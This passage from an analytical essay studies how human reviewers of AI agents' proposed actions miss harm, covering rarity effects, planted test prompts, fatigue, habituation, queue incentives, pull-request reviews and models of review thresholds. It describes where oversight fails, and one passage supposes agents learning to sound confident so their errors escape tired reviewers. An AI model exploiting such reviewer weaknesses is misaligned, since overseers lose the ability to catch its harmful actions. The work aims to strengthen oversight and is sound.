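One experiment on email security is closer to the work of approving actions. Participants in a simulated clerical job each handled 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The researchers describe a "prevalence paradox", in which better automatic filtering makes people more likely to miss the attacks that remain. At the 1% rate, though, each person saw only about three attacks, so the experiment gives little information about any one person's catch rate.

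Recent work on AI output gives only indirect evidence. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors people saw, but measured how much they would then bid to use the AI, not how many errors they caught. Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, found that doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, but did not compare error rates. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did vary the error rate, but the reviewer was a language model. When told how often drafts contained errors, it checked more as errors became more common.

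Participants in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan saw harmful requests often, and they caught a much larger share of them than Anthropic's testers did. These catch rates for approval prompts are consistent with a low-prevalence effect, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap is due to rarity.

### When rarity makes people stricter

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to be consistent.

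In the last of the seven studies, which resembles an approval step, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. After 96 decisions, clearly unethical proposals became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, once an agent stops proposing dangerous deletions, a reviewer might start to object to harmless commands that read a settings file.

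Which effect appears seems to depend on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found the low-prevalence effect when people were told after each answer whether they were right, and concept change when they were not. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) reports the usual rise in misses among 106 people who received feedback, but no reliable effect on misses among 98 who did not. One explanation is that people who are often told that nothing was there learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, people who keep answering "no" may begin to doubt their idea of the target.

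The low-prevalence effect doesn't always require feedback, however. Fleck and Mitroff gave people no feedback but told them how rare the tools would be. The effect may therefore depend more on how rare people expect targets to be than on how they formed that expectation.

A developer who approves a sound command usually sees it work straight away, which reinforces the habit of approving. After rejecting a command, the developer may never learn whether it would have done harm. For routine commands, the low-prevalence effect is therefore more likely than concept change. Concept change is more plausible for a compliance officer who judges requests to share customer data by a vague standard and never learns the outcome. The same person could show both effects, approving a disguised harmful command by habit and objecting to an unusual but harmless one. The question is still open, and settling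 it would require an experiment that varies the share of harmful requests in a realistic approval task, with and without feedback.

Concept change would raise both h and f. In the running example, if f rose from 3% to 6%, the extra false rejections would cost 0.60 per action, so h would have to rise by at least 6 percentage points to offset them.

### The value of reviewing a safer agent

If the catch rate depends on the base rate, the harm that review averts per action is p·h(p)·L. Suppose a better agent cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 50% as a result. With the costs in the running example and f fixed at 3%:

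| | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted per action | 70 | 5 | 14 |
| Value of a check, V | +68.4 | +3.4 | 20 |
| Harmful actions approved per 10,000 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The agent proposes a tenth as many harmful actions, but the benefit of review falls fourteenfold and the number of harmful actions that get through falls only sixfold. A developer who assumed a constant catch rate would expect 3 harmful actions to get through at the lower base rate, but 5 do. If h fell purely because the reviewer became more lenient, f would fall too, to about 0.8%, but V would rise only from 3.40 to 3.84.

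Suppose h keeps falling by 20 percentage points for each tenfold drop in p, as on a logarithmic curve. Review would then stop being worthwhile once fewer than about one action in 2,600 was harmful, compared with one in 4,400 if h had stayed at 70%. Making the agent safer would still reduce the harm that gets through, unless the reviewer caught more than about 91% of harmful actions. On this curve, h is that high only when more than a tenth of all actions are harmful.

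An automatic filter that blocks some harmful actions before review lowers p, the share of harmful actions among those the reviewer sees, as a better agent would. A review threshold that sends only riskier actions to the reviewer can raise p.

### Is it rational to be less vigilant?

There is a good case that the low-prevalence effect is a reasonable response to rare harm. Evans and colleagues call it "probably adaptive" in most situations, since someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is usually wrong. The best criterion also rises as p falls. A reviewer who catches 70% of harmful actions and rejects 3% of sound ones has a d′ of 2.4. With the costs in the running example, a reviewer with that d′ who used the best criterion would catch 97% of harmful actions at a base rate of 1% and 82% at 0.1%. So a fall in h does not by itself show carelessness.

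People may not raise their standard of evidence enough when targets become rare. When the share of pictures containing a tool fell from half to 2% in Fleck and Mitroff's study, the odds against a tool rose 49-fold. Participants' hit and false-alarm rates imply that they required evidence only about 19 times as strong as before.

Careful review also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* puts a full check of a draft at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours. With those figures, checking every draft saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

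Skimming can work against the principal's interests, because the reviewer saves effort while the principal bears most of the loss if something goes wrong. In the running example, the expected harm is 10 units per action even at a base rate of 0.1%, which would justify several minutes of attention from a reviewer skilled enough to use them.

People also seem to respond more to rarity than to what is at stake. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for finding rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect, but prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted. Fleck and Mitroff warned participants not to answer "absent" automatically, yet the group without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools. The Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control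 over the effect.

The defence of reduced vigilance therefore justifies a more lenient criterion, but not wandering attention or slips, which let harm through without making good decisions any easier. The defence also assumes that the reviewer started from a sensible criterion, but the reviewer in the table was too lenient at both base rates. At a base rate of 0.1%, moving to the best criterion would raise V from 3.40 to 5.84.

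### Planting test cases

If people miss harmful actions because they rarely see any, one remedy is to show them more. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was a test. Airports use the system to train screeners and monitor each one's performance, and those who fall below a set standard must retrain.

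*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. The system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

Another approach is a short burst of practice in which targets are common. This was the only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 that helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. People searched pictures, half of which contained a target, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

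In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with test cases scattered through the work. The 102 students looked for a letter T in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained one, and in 50 extra displays with feedback. The two methods helped about equally, with no detectable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, scattered test cases raised the share of real targets that people found from 68.7% to 74.4%. People benefited even when the test displays weren't identified, probably because targets seemed more common.

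Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar idea on a commercial medical labelling platform. There, 290 people judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. A third of the images came with feedback. Cancer appeared in 20% of the images without feedback. In those with feedback, it appeared in 20% for some people and 50% for others. The higher share reduced misses but increased false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile for approvals when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but it probably reflects a change in people's criterion for reporting cancer rather than an improvement in their skill at detecting it.

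Test prompts seem to add little burden by comparison. Suppose a reviewer sees 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. Adding 91 harmful test prompts would raise the apparent base rate to 1% and take 91 units of review time. If this raised h from 50% back to 70%, it would prevent 20,000 units of harm, and f could rise by almost 10 percentage points before the gain disappeared.

But 91 test prompts may be far too few. The cases that Evans and colleagues added also raised prevalence to about 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers. Becker and colleagues planted enough targets to raise the share from 10% to 25%. Reaching even 10% in the approval example would take 1,100 test prompts, or 0.11 units of review time per real action. This is still much less review time than a second approver would need, though *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not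 improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

The greater danger is that reviewers learn only what the test cases look like. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for both a T and an O, but some of them saw only one of these letters in the test cases. Those people found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter most common in the tests.

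If every test prompt is a crude deletion command, a reviewer may become better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a payment to the wrong account. Suppose deletions make up half of an agent's harmful actions, and the tests raise the catch rate for deletions from 50% to 70% while the rate for other harmful actions stays at 50%. The overall catch rate is then 60%, although the test results show 70%. Replaying the agent's own past mistakes would match its real harmful actions more closely, as long as the system never carries out a test action that the reviewer approves.

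Frequent tests also measure ordinary performance poorly, because they change how vigilant reviewers are. Evans and colleagues suggest using inserted cases to audit screening, and they inserted theirs so sparsely that no radiologist reported recognising one during ordinary work. A developer who wants both an audit and a remedy could measure h with a few disguised test prompts over several months, then add many more and check whether h improves on kinds of harm the tests didn't include.

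## Workload, time pressure and repetition in professional reviewing

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start of a session. What looks like fatigue over a working day can have several causes. Reviewers may have too little time for each case. Their attention may fade over a long watch (the vigilance decrement), or they may have seen a prompt so often that they no longer take it in (habituation). Requests may also be piling up, and approving them is the quickest way to clear them. A break may restore attention, but it also lets more requests pile up.

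| Cause | Main effect on the reviewer | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time per case | d′ falls, because the reviewer has less evidence | More time or fewer cases |
| Long watch | d′ can fall when signals are brief; the criterion rises when people set their own pace | Breaks, or control over the pace |
| Repeated prompts | The criterion rises, and d′ falls once the reviewer stops reading | Fewer repeats and more informative prompts |
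| Queue pressure | The criterion rises | Making rejection as quick as approval |

### Less time for each case

US patent examiners provide an unusually good test of what happens when reviewers get less time. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications to judge whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it has to grant it. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by 10% to 15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, the time allowed drops from 45 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23 at the highest.

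As their time roughly halved, the same examiners' grant rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis adjusts for experience. The extra patents were probably weak. Among patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, the share allowed by both foreign offices was 7 points lower for patents granted by top-grade examiners than for those granted by bottom-grade examiners. If the extra patents caused that whole difference, both offices would have allowed about 3% to 23% of them, compared with 44% of all patents in the sample.

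Promotion to the two highest steps also gives examiners the right to sign off on some or all of their own decisions, so the rise in grants could reflect lighter supervision. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where formal supervision stayed the same. Obviousness rejections, which take the most searching, fell the most, as one would expect if examiners were short of time. Within each grade, grant rates eventually drifted back down, which would be odd if supervisors were steadily relaxing their scrutiny. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that informal relaxation could still explain some of the effect.

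An examiner who searches less has less evidence, which lowers d′. The resulting errors seem to be mostly wrong grants, because an examiner who finds no grounds for rejection has to approve. Wrong rejections are also possible in principle, but Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by time-pressed examiners.

Approval steps have the same bias, since a reviewer who notices nothing wrong will normally click "Yes". Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to spot a danger in each additional second of looking, and catches 60% of harmful actions in one minute. They would catch 37% in half a minute and 84% in two minutes. With the costs in the running example and a false-rejection rate of 3%, a check is worth +2.58 at half a minute, +4.40 at one minute and +5.80 at two. Two independent reviewers with a minute each would also catch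 84%, but their combined check would be worth only +5.22 because they would wrongly reject more actions.

Experts probably gain less from extra time than this model implies, because they notice at first glance much of what they will ever notice. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling a radiologist's reading speed raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. A radiologist who missed 10% of findings would then miss 12.5%, whereas the model predicts 32%. Extra time also does not help if the prompt and everything the reviewer can open from it look normal.

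Programmers' rule of thumb for how fast to review code comes largely from a 2006 study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, ran the study and recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at once, at under 500 lines an hour, because faster and larger reviews found fewer defects per thousand lines. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and small changes may have had more defects per line. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) had better data, from programmers on a training course who recorded every defect, including those they found only later. After adjusting for each programmer's ability, they also found that slower reviews caught more defects, and recommended 200 lines an hour or less.

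### Reading volume and the hour of the shift

Some of the evidence that radiologists make more errors on busy days is weaker than it looks. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* analysed 2.9 million examinations at a company whose radiologists work remotely. Shifts averaged 68 examinations overall, and shifts with a major error averaged 119. But a shift with twice as many examinations has twice as many chances for an error. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average volume of shifts with an error would be the mean for all shifts plus the variance divided by that mean. With the published mean of 67.6 and standard deviation of 60.2, that comes to 121. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an examination on a busy shift was riskier than one on a quiet shift.

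The same study found that errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. This could be because radiologists were tired, or because they read more scans in those hours.

*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate at a Large Academic Medical Center* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by counting errors per scan. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts with up to 19 brain and spine scans, and 2.60 on shifts with 29 or more. The gap is large, but it comes from one department, and Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cut-offs that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate a difference. They also couldn't adjust for how difficult the scans were. If busy shifts contained more simple scans, as they suspect, the true effect of volume would be larger. Because they did not separate missed findings from false alarms, the rates can't show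 whether d′ fell.

Night work has a smaller and less consistent effect. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites rates of major errors for MRI and blood-vessel scans of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight, but the rates for other scans were nearly the same, at 0.13% and 0.14%. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists through analysis of correction rates in emergency radiology reports*, senior colleagues corrected 25% of junior radiologists' daytime reports and 22% of their night reports, a difference that could be due to chance. The junior radiologists had fewer reports per hour at night, which may have offset any tiredness.

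### Attention over a long watch

The idea that attention fades during a long watch comes from wartime radar. A 1944 Royal Air Force report found that operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They too got worse after half an hour. Later laboratory work found the largest declines when events came quickly, or when people had to compare each event with one they remembered.

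Breast screening is a better guide to approval prompts, because the images, like the prompts, stay available until the reader decides. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England, examined by 360 readers. The readers found cancers at the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over a run, they sped up from 74 to 55 seconds a case, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Their d′ stayed about the same and their criterion rose. In part of the data, two readers went through the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so the order of the patients can't explain it.

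*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches?* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway. Radiologists' sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the 10th case in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th, and the share of healthy women they flagged fell from 5.2% to 4.1%. These figures give a d′ of 2.83 and 2.81, so nearly all the change came from radiologists becoming less willing to flag a case (a stricter criterion). Both values of d′ are too high because the study counted only cancers that at least one of the two readers had flagged.

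Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers could adopt a stricter standard of evidence without missing more cancers because they began by recalling so many doubtful cases. Norwegian readers started from a different point on their ROC curve, where a similar shift led them to miss more cancers.

In the running example, a shift as large as the English one would lower a middling reviewer's catch rate from 60% to about 53% and the value of a check from 4.40 to about 3.9. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers would require a shift about four times as large if their skill stayed the same, so time on task alone is unlikely to explain all of it. A person who watches an agent's log scroll past instead of answering prompts is in a position more like the radar operator's, and their catch rate may fall further.

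### The parole judges

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported a much larger decline in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*. Across 1,112 rulings, eight Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after a food break. They attributed this to repeated decisions wearing judges down until they fall back on the easiest answer, which is to refuse.

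But the cases did not come in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that the boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and that those without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they adjusted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end sessions with short ones, which are mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce a good part of the drop.

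Later research has not established the general claim. Twenty-three laboratories tried in 2016 to replicate the underlying effect, that self-control weakens with use, and found an effect close to zero. Field results are mixed. Linder and colleagues (2014) found that the odds of a doctor prescribing antibiotics for a respiratory infection were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. Andersson and colleagues (2025) found no decision fatigue among Swedish nurses who advise callers by telephone.

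Case order can also mislead people who study screening. In the Norwegian data, the first three readings in a batch contained nearly twice as many detected cancers as readings after the 66th, probably because staff sometimes pointed out suspicious cases in advance. Backmann and colleagues left those readings out of their main analysis. Agents also typically read files before they change or deploy anything, so a developer who wants to know whether reviewers get worse during a session should place test prompts at random points in it.

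### Alerts that repeat themselves

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and doctors can override the warnings, much as a developer can approve a prompt. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined a sample of overrides and judged about half appropriate.

Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because they have seen the alerts before. Among 112 primary-care clinicians, acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The clinicians' general workload had no detectable effect, and their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. Patients who set off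 many alerts are usually sicker, and their doctors may have better reasons to override, so the number of reminders may not explain all of the 30% drop.

A doctor who has already considered a warning for a patient loses little by ignoring it the second time. Habituation does more harm when a familiar prompt can hide something new, as `cargo build` can. A developer who has approved that command 50 times has no reason to look further. Anderson and colleagues (2015) found in brain scans that people's visual response to a computer security warning dropped sharply by the second viewing, but dropped less if the warning's appearance changed. The effect of changing a prompt's colours at random would probably wear off too. Highlighting what differs from the last approved build would give the reviewer a reason to look.

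### When approval is the quickest way out

A queue can make reviewers more lenient without making them less skilled. Frakes and Wasserman note that a patent examiner can allow an application with essentially no justification, while even a vague rejection takes longer to write. The applicant can then reply to the rejection, and the examiner must review the application again. An approval prompt is similar if "Yes" takes one click and "No" means explaining the problem and waiting for another attempt.

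Suppose a reviewer with the middling reviewer's d′ of 2.1 bears 1% of the loss from a harmful action, a share of 100 units, and spends 5 units of their own time on each rejection. They benefit from rejecting an action only if it has more than a 5% chance of being harmful, while the principal would want them to reject anything above 0.2%. This reviewer catches 21% of harmful actions, and a check is worth +1.11. If a rejection took only 1 unit of time, they would catch 49% and a check would be worth +3.62. A button that rejects the action and prompts the agent for an explanation might achieve that, and it would cost far less than training.

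Telling the same reviewer to take more breaks would not affect the 5 units. Managers can also make the problem worse by measuring how fast reviewers clear requests, since this penalizes reviewers for rejecting them.

### Reviewers of agents' pull requests

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's reviews of agents' code change with experience. The data came from public projects on GitHub, where coding agents such as Copilot and Devin submit pull requests that a person can approve, send back or comment on. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests.

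Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments on particular lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, a smaller gap because halves average out a gradual rise. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

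The median time between a request appearing and being reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think requests waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time actively inspecting them. But they had no record of inspection time, and longer waits were not associated with significantly more approvals.

For comparison, they collected 11,415 reviews of requests written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, they approved 29.1% of people's requests, about 10 points below the rate for agents' requests, so they had not become more lenient about everything. But these are monthly averages that don't track individual reviewers, and the mix of work may have changed. If programmers began to give agents the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, approval would rise for agents and fall for people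 even if every reviewer kept the same standards. The typical size of agents' requests did not fall, but this doesn't rule out easier tasks, because a large change can still be easy to check.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as an explanation, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose. They argue that a reviewer who had learned to trust an agent would still inspect its code as closely, but greater trust is a good reason to inspect less. The decline in comments is also weak evidence of habituation, because people who approve a change usually have less to say about it. If approvals came with no inline comments and every other review kept the same number, the shift towards approval would by itself cut comments by 20%, nearly the whole decline.

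Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, so a rise in approval could reflect better requests or laxer reviewing. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of good requests and 5% of bad ones. Approval would rise from 27.9% to 42.4% if the share of good requests rose from 42% to 68%, or if that share stayed at 42% and reviewers began to approve 30% of bad requests. The agents did receive updates during the study, so their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time and found that experience mattered more, but half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and each person's experience grew as the months passed.

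Approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, but the smaller changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor could all be due to chance. The study is good evidence that people examine agents' work differently as they gain experience, but only weak evidence that they catch a smaller share of its faults. Checking how often projects later reversed or repaired the changes that reviewers approved early and late in their experience would help show whether they do.

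### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

All the changes described so far could happen within days or weeks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a slower change is also under way, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, so they become less able to recognise when the agent has done it badly. The argument extends Bainbridge's point that automation in process plants leaves operators least prepared for the moments when they are needed.

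The strongest evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from endoscopists in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using AI to detect polyps in some procedures. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 patients, and a change in the patients or the clinics' workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop. But it measured performance on real cases, which most of the other evidence does not. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity between brain regions in people writing essays with a language model, but these are very indirect evidence about whether a reviewer would miss a dangerous command.

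Other evidence is about habits more than lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time and are usually harmless, but they make the reviewer depend on material the agent may have produced.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the agent will learn to sound confident. Such training could remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss, which would make the agent's and the reviewers' errors more correlated. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened to any agent in use.

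Some reviewers get better with practice. Within each grade, patent examiners eventually granted fewer applications and made more rejections for obviousness, and Frakes and Wasserman suggest that they were learning how to build a case. English breast screening requires its readers to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, on the theory that volume maintains skill. Unlike a developer who reads an agent's summary and clicks "Yes", these examiners and readers do the searching themselves. The claim that oversight makes reviewers worse is therefore probably too broad, and more likely to be true where the agent does the part of the work that teaches people to recognize mistakes.

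People might also adapt to agents as they did to search engines, though Mitchell and colleagues are doubtful. They argue that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They recommend regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, planted errors and an end to output targets for reviewers. Of these, only regular work without AI would do much to restore lost skill. They also acknowledge that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

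### Limits on the working day

Some professions limit how much work a reviewer may do. In the United States, a person who screens cervical smears for cancer may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and must spread those 100 over at least eight hours, an average of nearly five minutes a slide. Congress passed the law behind this limit in 1988, after newspaper reports about laboratories where overworked screeners missed cancers.

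The cap's effect on missed cancers is hard to isolate because it applies nationwide, leaving no US laboratories without it for comparison. Many professionals consider it too high. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using automated imaging average no more than 70 slides per screener per day. Radiologists have looser guidance. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, the Royal College of Radiologists in Britain advises at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, and its Japanese counterpart advises four. The American College of Radiology has no equivalent. Ivanovic and colleagues propose 19 to 26 scans a shift, based only on their own hospital.

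Compulsory breaks have less support. Guidance for English cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening call for one every 20 to 30. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time caught no more simulated threats than screeners who could continue for up to an hour. In their own data, readers recalled more women after each break but found no more cancers. They estimate that the difference in recall rates between the start and end of a long run amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls in a programme screening two million women a year. They therefore recommend letting readers choose when to stop.

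Giving reviewers more time per case is better supported by evidence, but it is expensive. Frakes and Wasserman have proposed giving patent examiners more time per case. According to Jotwell, they estimate that this would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs.

Besides capping workload, the US smear rules require supervisors to set each screener's limit according to performance, review it at least every six months, and not treat the maximum as a target. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that screeners judged normal. For an approval step, the equivalent would be to recheck a sample of approved actions and give fewer requests to reviewers who had approved harmful ones.

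## How the review threshold changes the reviewer

Lowering the review threshold gives the reviewer more requests and makes harmful ones rarer, and both changes can lower the catch rate for every request, including the most dangerous ones. The threshold and the reviewer's accuracy therefore depend on each other:

1. The threshold fixes how many actions reach the reviewer each day (n) and what share of them are harmful (p).
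2. Workload and rarity then affect h and f.
3. h and f determine which actions are worth sending, and so what the threshold should have been.

By the value formula, an action with a chance π of being harmful is worth reviewing if π is above (c + fD) / (hL + fD), which is also the break-even base rate p*. With the costs in the running example and f at 3%, this threshold is 0.018% for a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions and 0.16% for one who catches 10%. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.018% may send the reviewer so many requests that their catch rate falls from 90% to 10%.

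### A day of 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful on average. A risk score ranks them, and the riskiest n contain a share 1 − e^(−n/100) of the harm, so the riskiest 100 contain 63% of it. A reviewer who checks those n actions catches a share 0.9 − 0.004n of the harmful ones among them, with a minimum of 0.1. All these figures are invented. The last column uses the running example's costs (L = 10,000, D = 20, c = 1) with f fixed at 3%.

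| Actions reviewed | Share of harm in the queue | Catch rate | Share of all harm caught | Daily value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 80% | 18% | +1,730 |
| 50 | 39% | 70% | 28% | +2,670 |
| 85 | 57% | 56% | 32% | +3,070 |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 32% | +3,000 |
| 150 | 78% | 30% | 23% | +2,090 |
| 200 | 86% | 10% | 9% | +550 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 10% | −600 |

Reviewing about 85 actions catches roughly three times as much harm as reviewing all 1,000, although 43% of the harm never reaches the reviewer.

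A developer who tests the reviewer on a quiet day might measure a catch rate of 90% and treat it as fixed. The break-even rule would then send the riskiest 403 actions a day to the reviewer, and the developer would expect to catch 88% of the harm. With that many requests, the reviewer catches only 10% of what they see, so review would actually catch just under 10% of the harm.

Measuring h again doesn't solve the problem. When h is 10%, the rule sends 183 actions to the reviewer. At that volume, h rises to 17%, so the rule sends 234, and h falls back to 10%. The developer could keep adjusting the threshold forever, alternating between 183 and 234 actions.

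Only one threshold is consistent with the reviewer accuracy it produces. It sends about 197 actions to review, and with that many actions the reviewer has an 11% catch rate, the same rate used to set the threshold. Any other threshold rests on a wrong catch rate. But even at the consistent threshold, review catches less than 10% of all harm. Consistency isn't enough because the rule sends an action to review whenever that review is worthwhile on its own, without accounting for how it affects the rest of the queue.

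### When one more request is worth sending

Let G be the expected number of harmful actions among the n requests. The daily value of review is

G·h·L − (n − G)·f·D − n·c

Now add one action with a chance π of being harmful, and suppose this lowers the catch rate by Δh, to h. The daily value rises only if

π·h·L − (1 − π)·f·D − c > G·L·Δh

The left side is the value of reviewing the new action. The right side is the harm that the reviewer now misses among the requests already in the queue. If the longer queue also makes the reviewer more lenient, so that f falls by Δf, the saving of (n − G)·D·Δf is subtracted from the right side.

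In the example, sending the 150th action for review loses more than it gains. The action has a 0.22% chance of being harmful, and reviewing it is worth about 5 units on its own. But adding it lowers the catch rate by 0.4 percentage points on a queue that already contains about 0.77 harmful actions on average, which loses about 31 units. A developer who looked only at the 150th action would miss this loss and send it.

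If the loss from a harmful action is very large, c and D hardly matter, and one more request is worth sending if it raises the amount of harm in the queue by a larger percentage than it lowers the catch rate. Both percentages are about 0.7% at 87 requests, so the best queue is about that long. Including c and D shortens it slightly, to about 84.

### When reviewing everything catches the most

The result depends on how quickly accuracy falls. In the next table, the risk score stays the same and the catch rate still starts at 90% and never falls below 10%.

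| Fall in catch rate per extra request | Queue that catches the most harm | Harm caught | Harm caught by reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 446 | 85% | 80% |
| 0.1 points | 207 | 61% | 10% |
| 0.2 points | 141 | 47% | 10% |
| 0.4 points | 87 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.8 points | 49 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

Reviewing everything is nearly as good as the best queue if the reviewer's accuracy barely falls. A short queue also has no advantage if accuracy collapses almost at once, because the reviewer tires before reaching enough of the harm. With the best short queue in the last row, 21 actions, the reviewer catches only 9%.

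How low a reviewer's accuracy can fall matters at least as much as how quickly it falls as the queue grows. In the original example, if a reviewer facing 1,000 prompts still caught more than 32% of harmful actions, reviewing everything would catch more than reviewing any short queue.

A short queue also depends on a good risk score. This table returns to a fall of 0.4 points per request.

| Share of harm in the riskiest 100 actions | Queue that catches the most harm | Harm caught |
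|---|---|---|
| 99% | 46 | 64% |
| 86% | 70 | 47% |
| 63% | 87 | 32% |
| 29% | 103 | 15% |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 1,000 | 10% |

If the score is useless, the best short queue catches about 5% of the harm and reviewing everything catches 10%. But reviewing everything loses 1,600 units a day in time and blocked work, so it is better than spot-checking about a hundred random actions only if L is above roughly 29,000.

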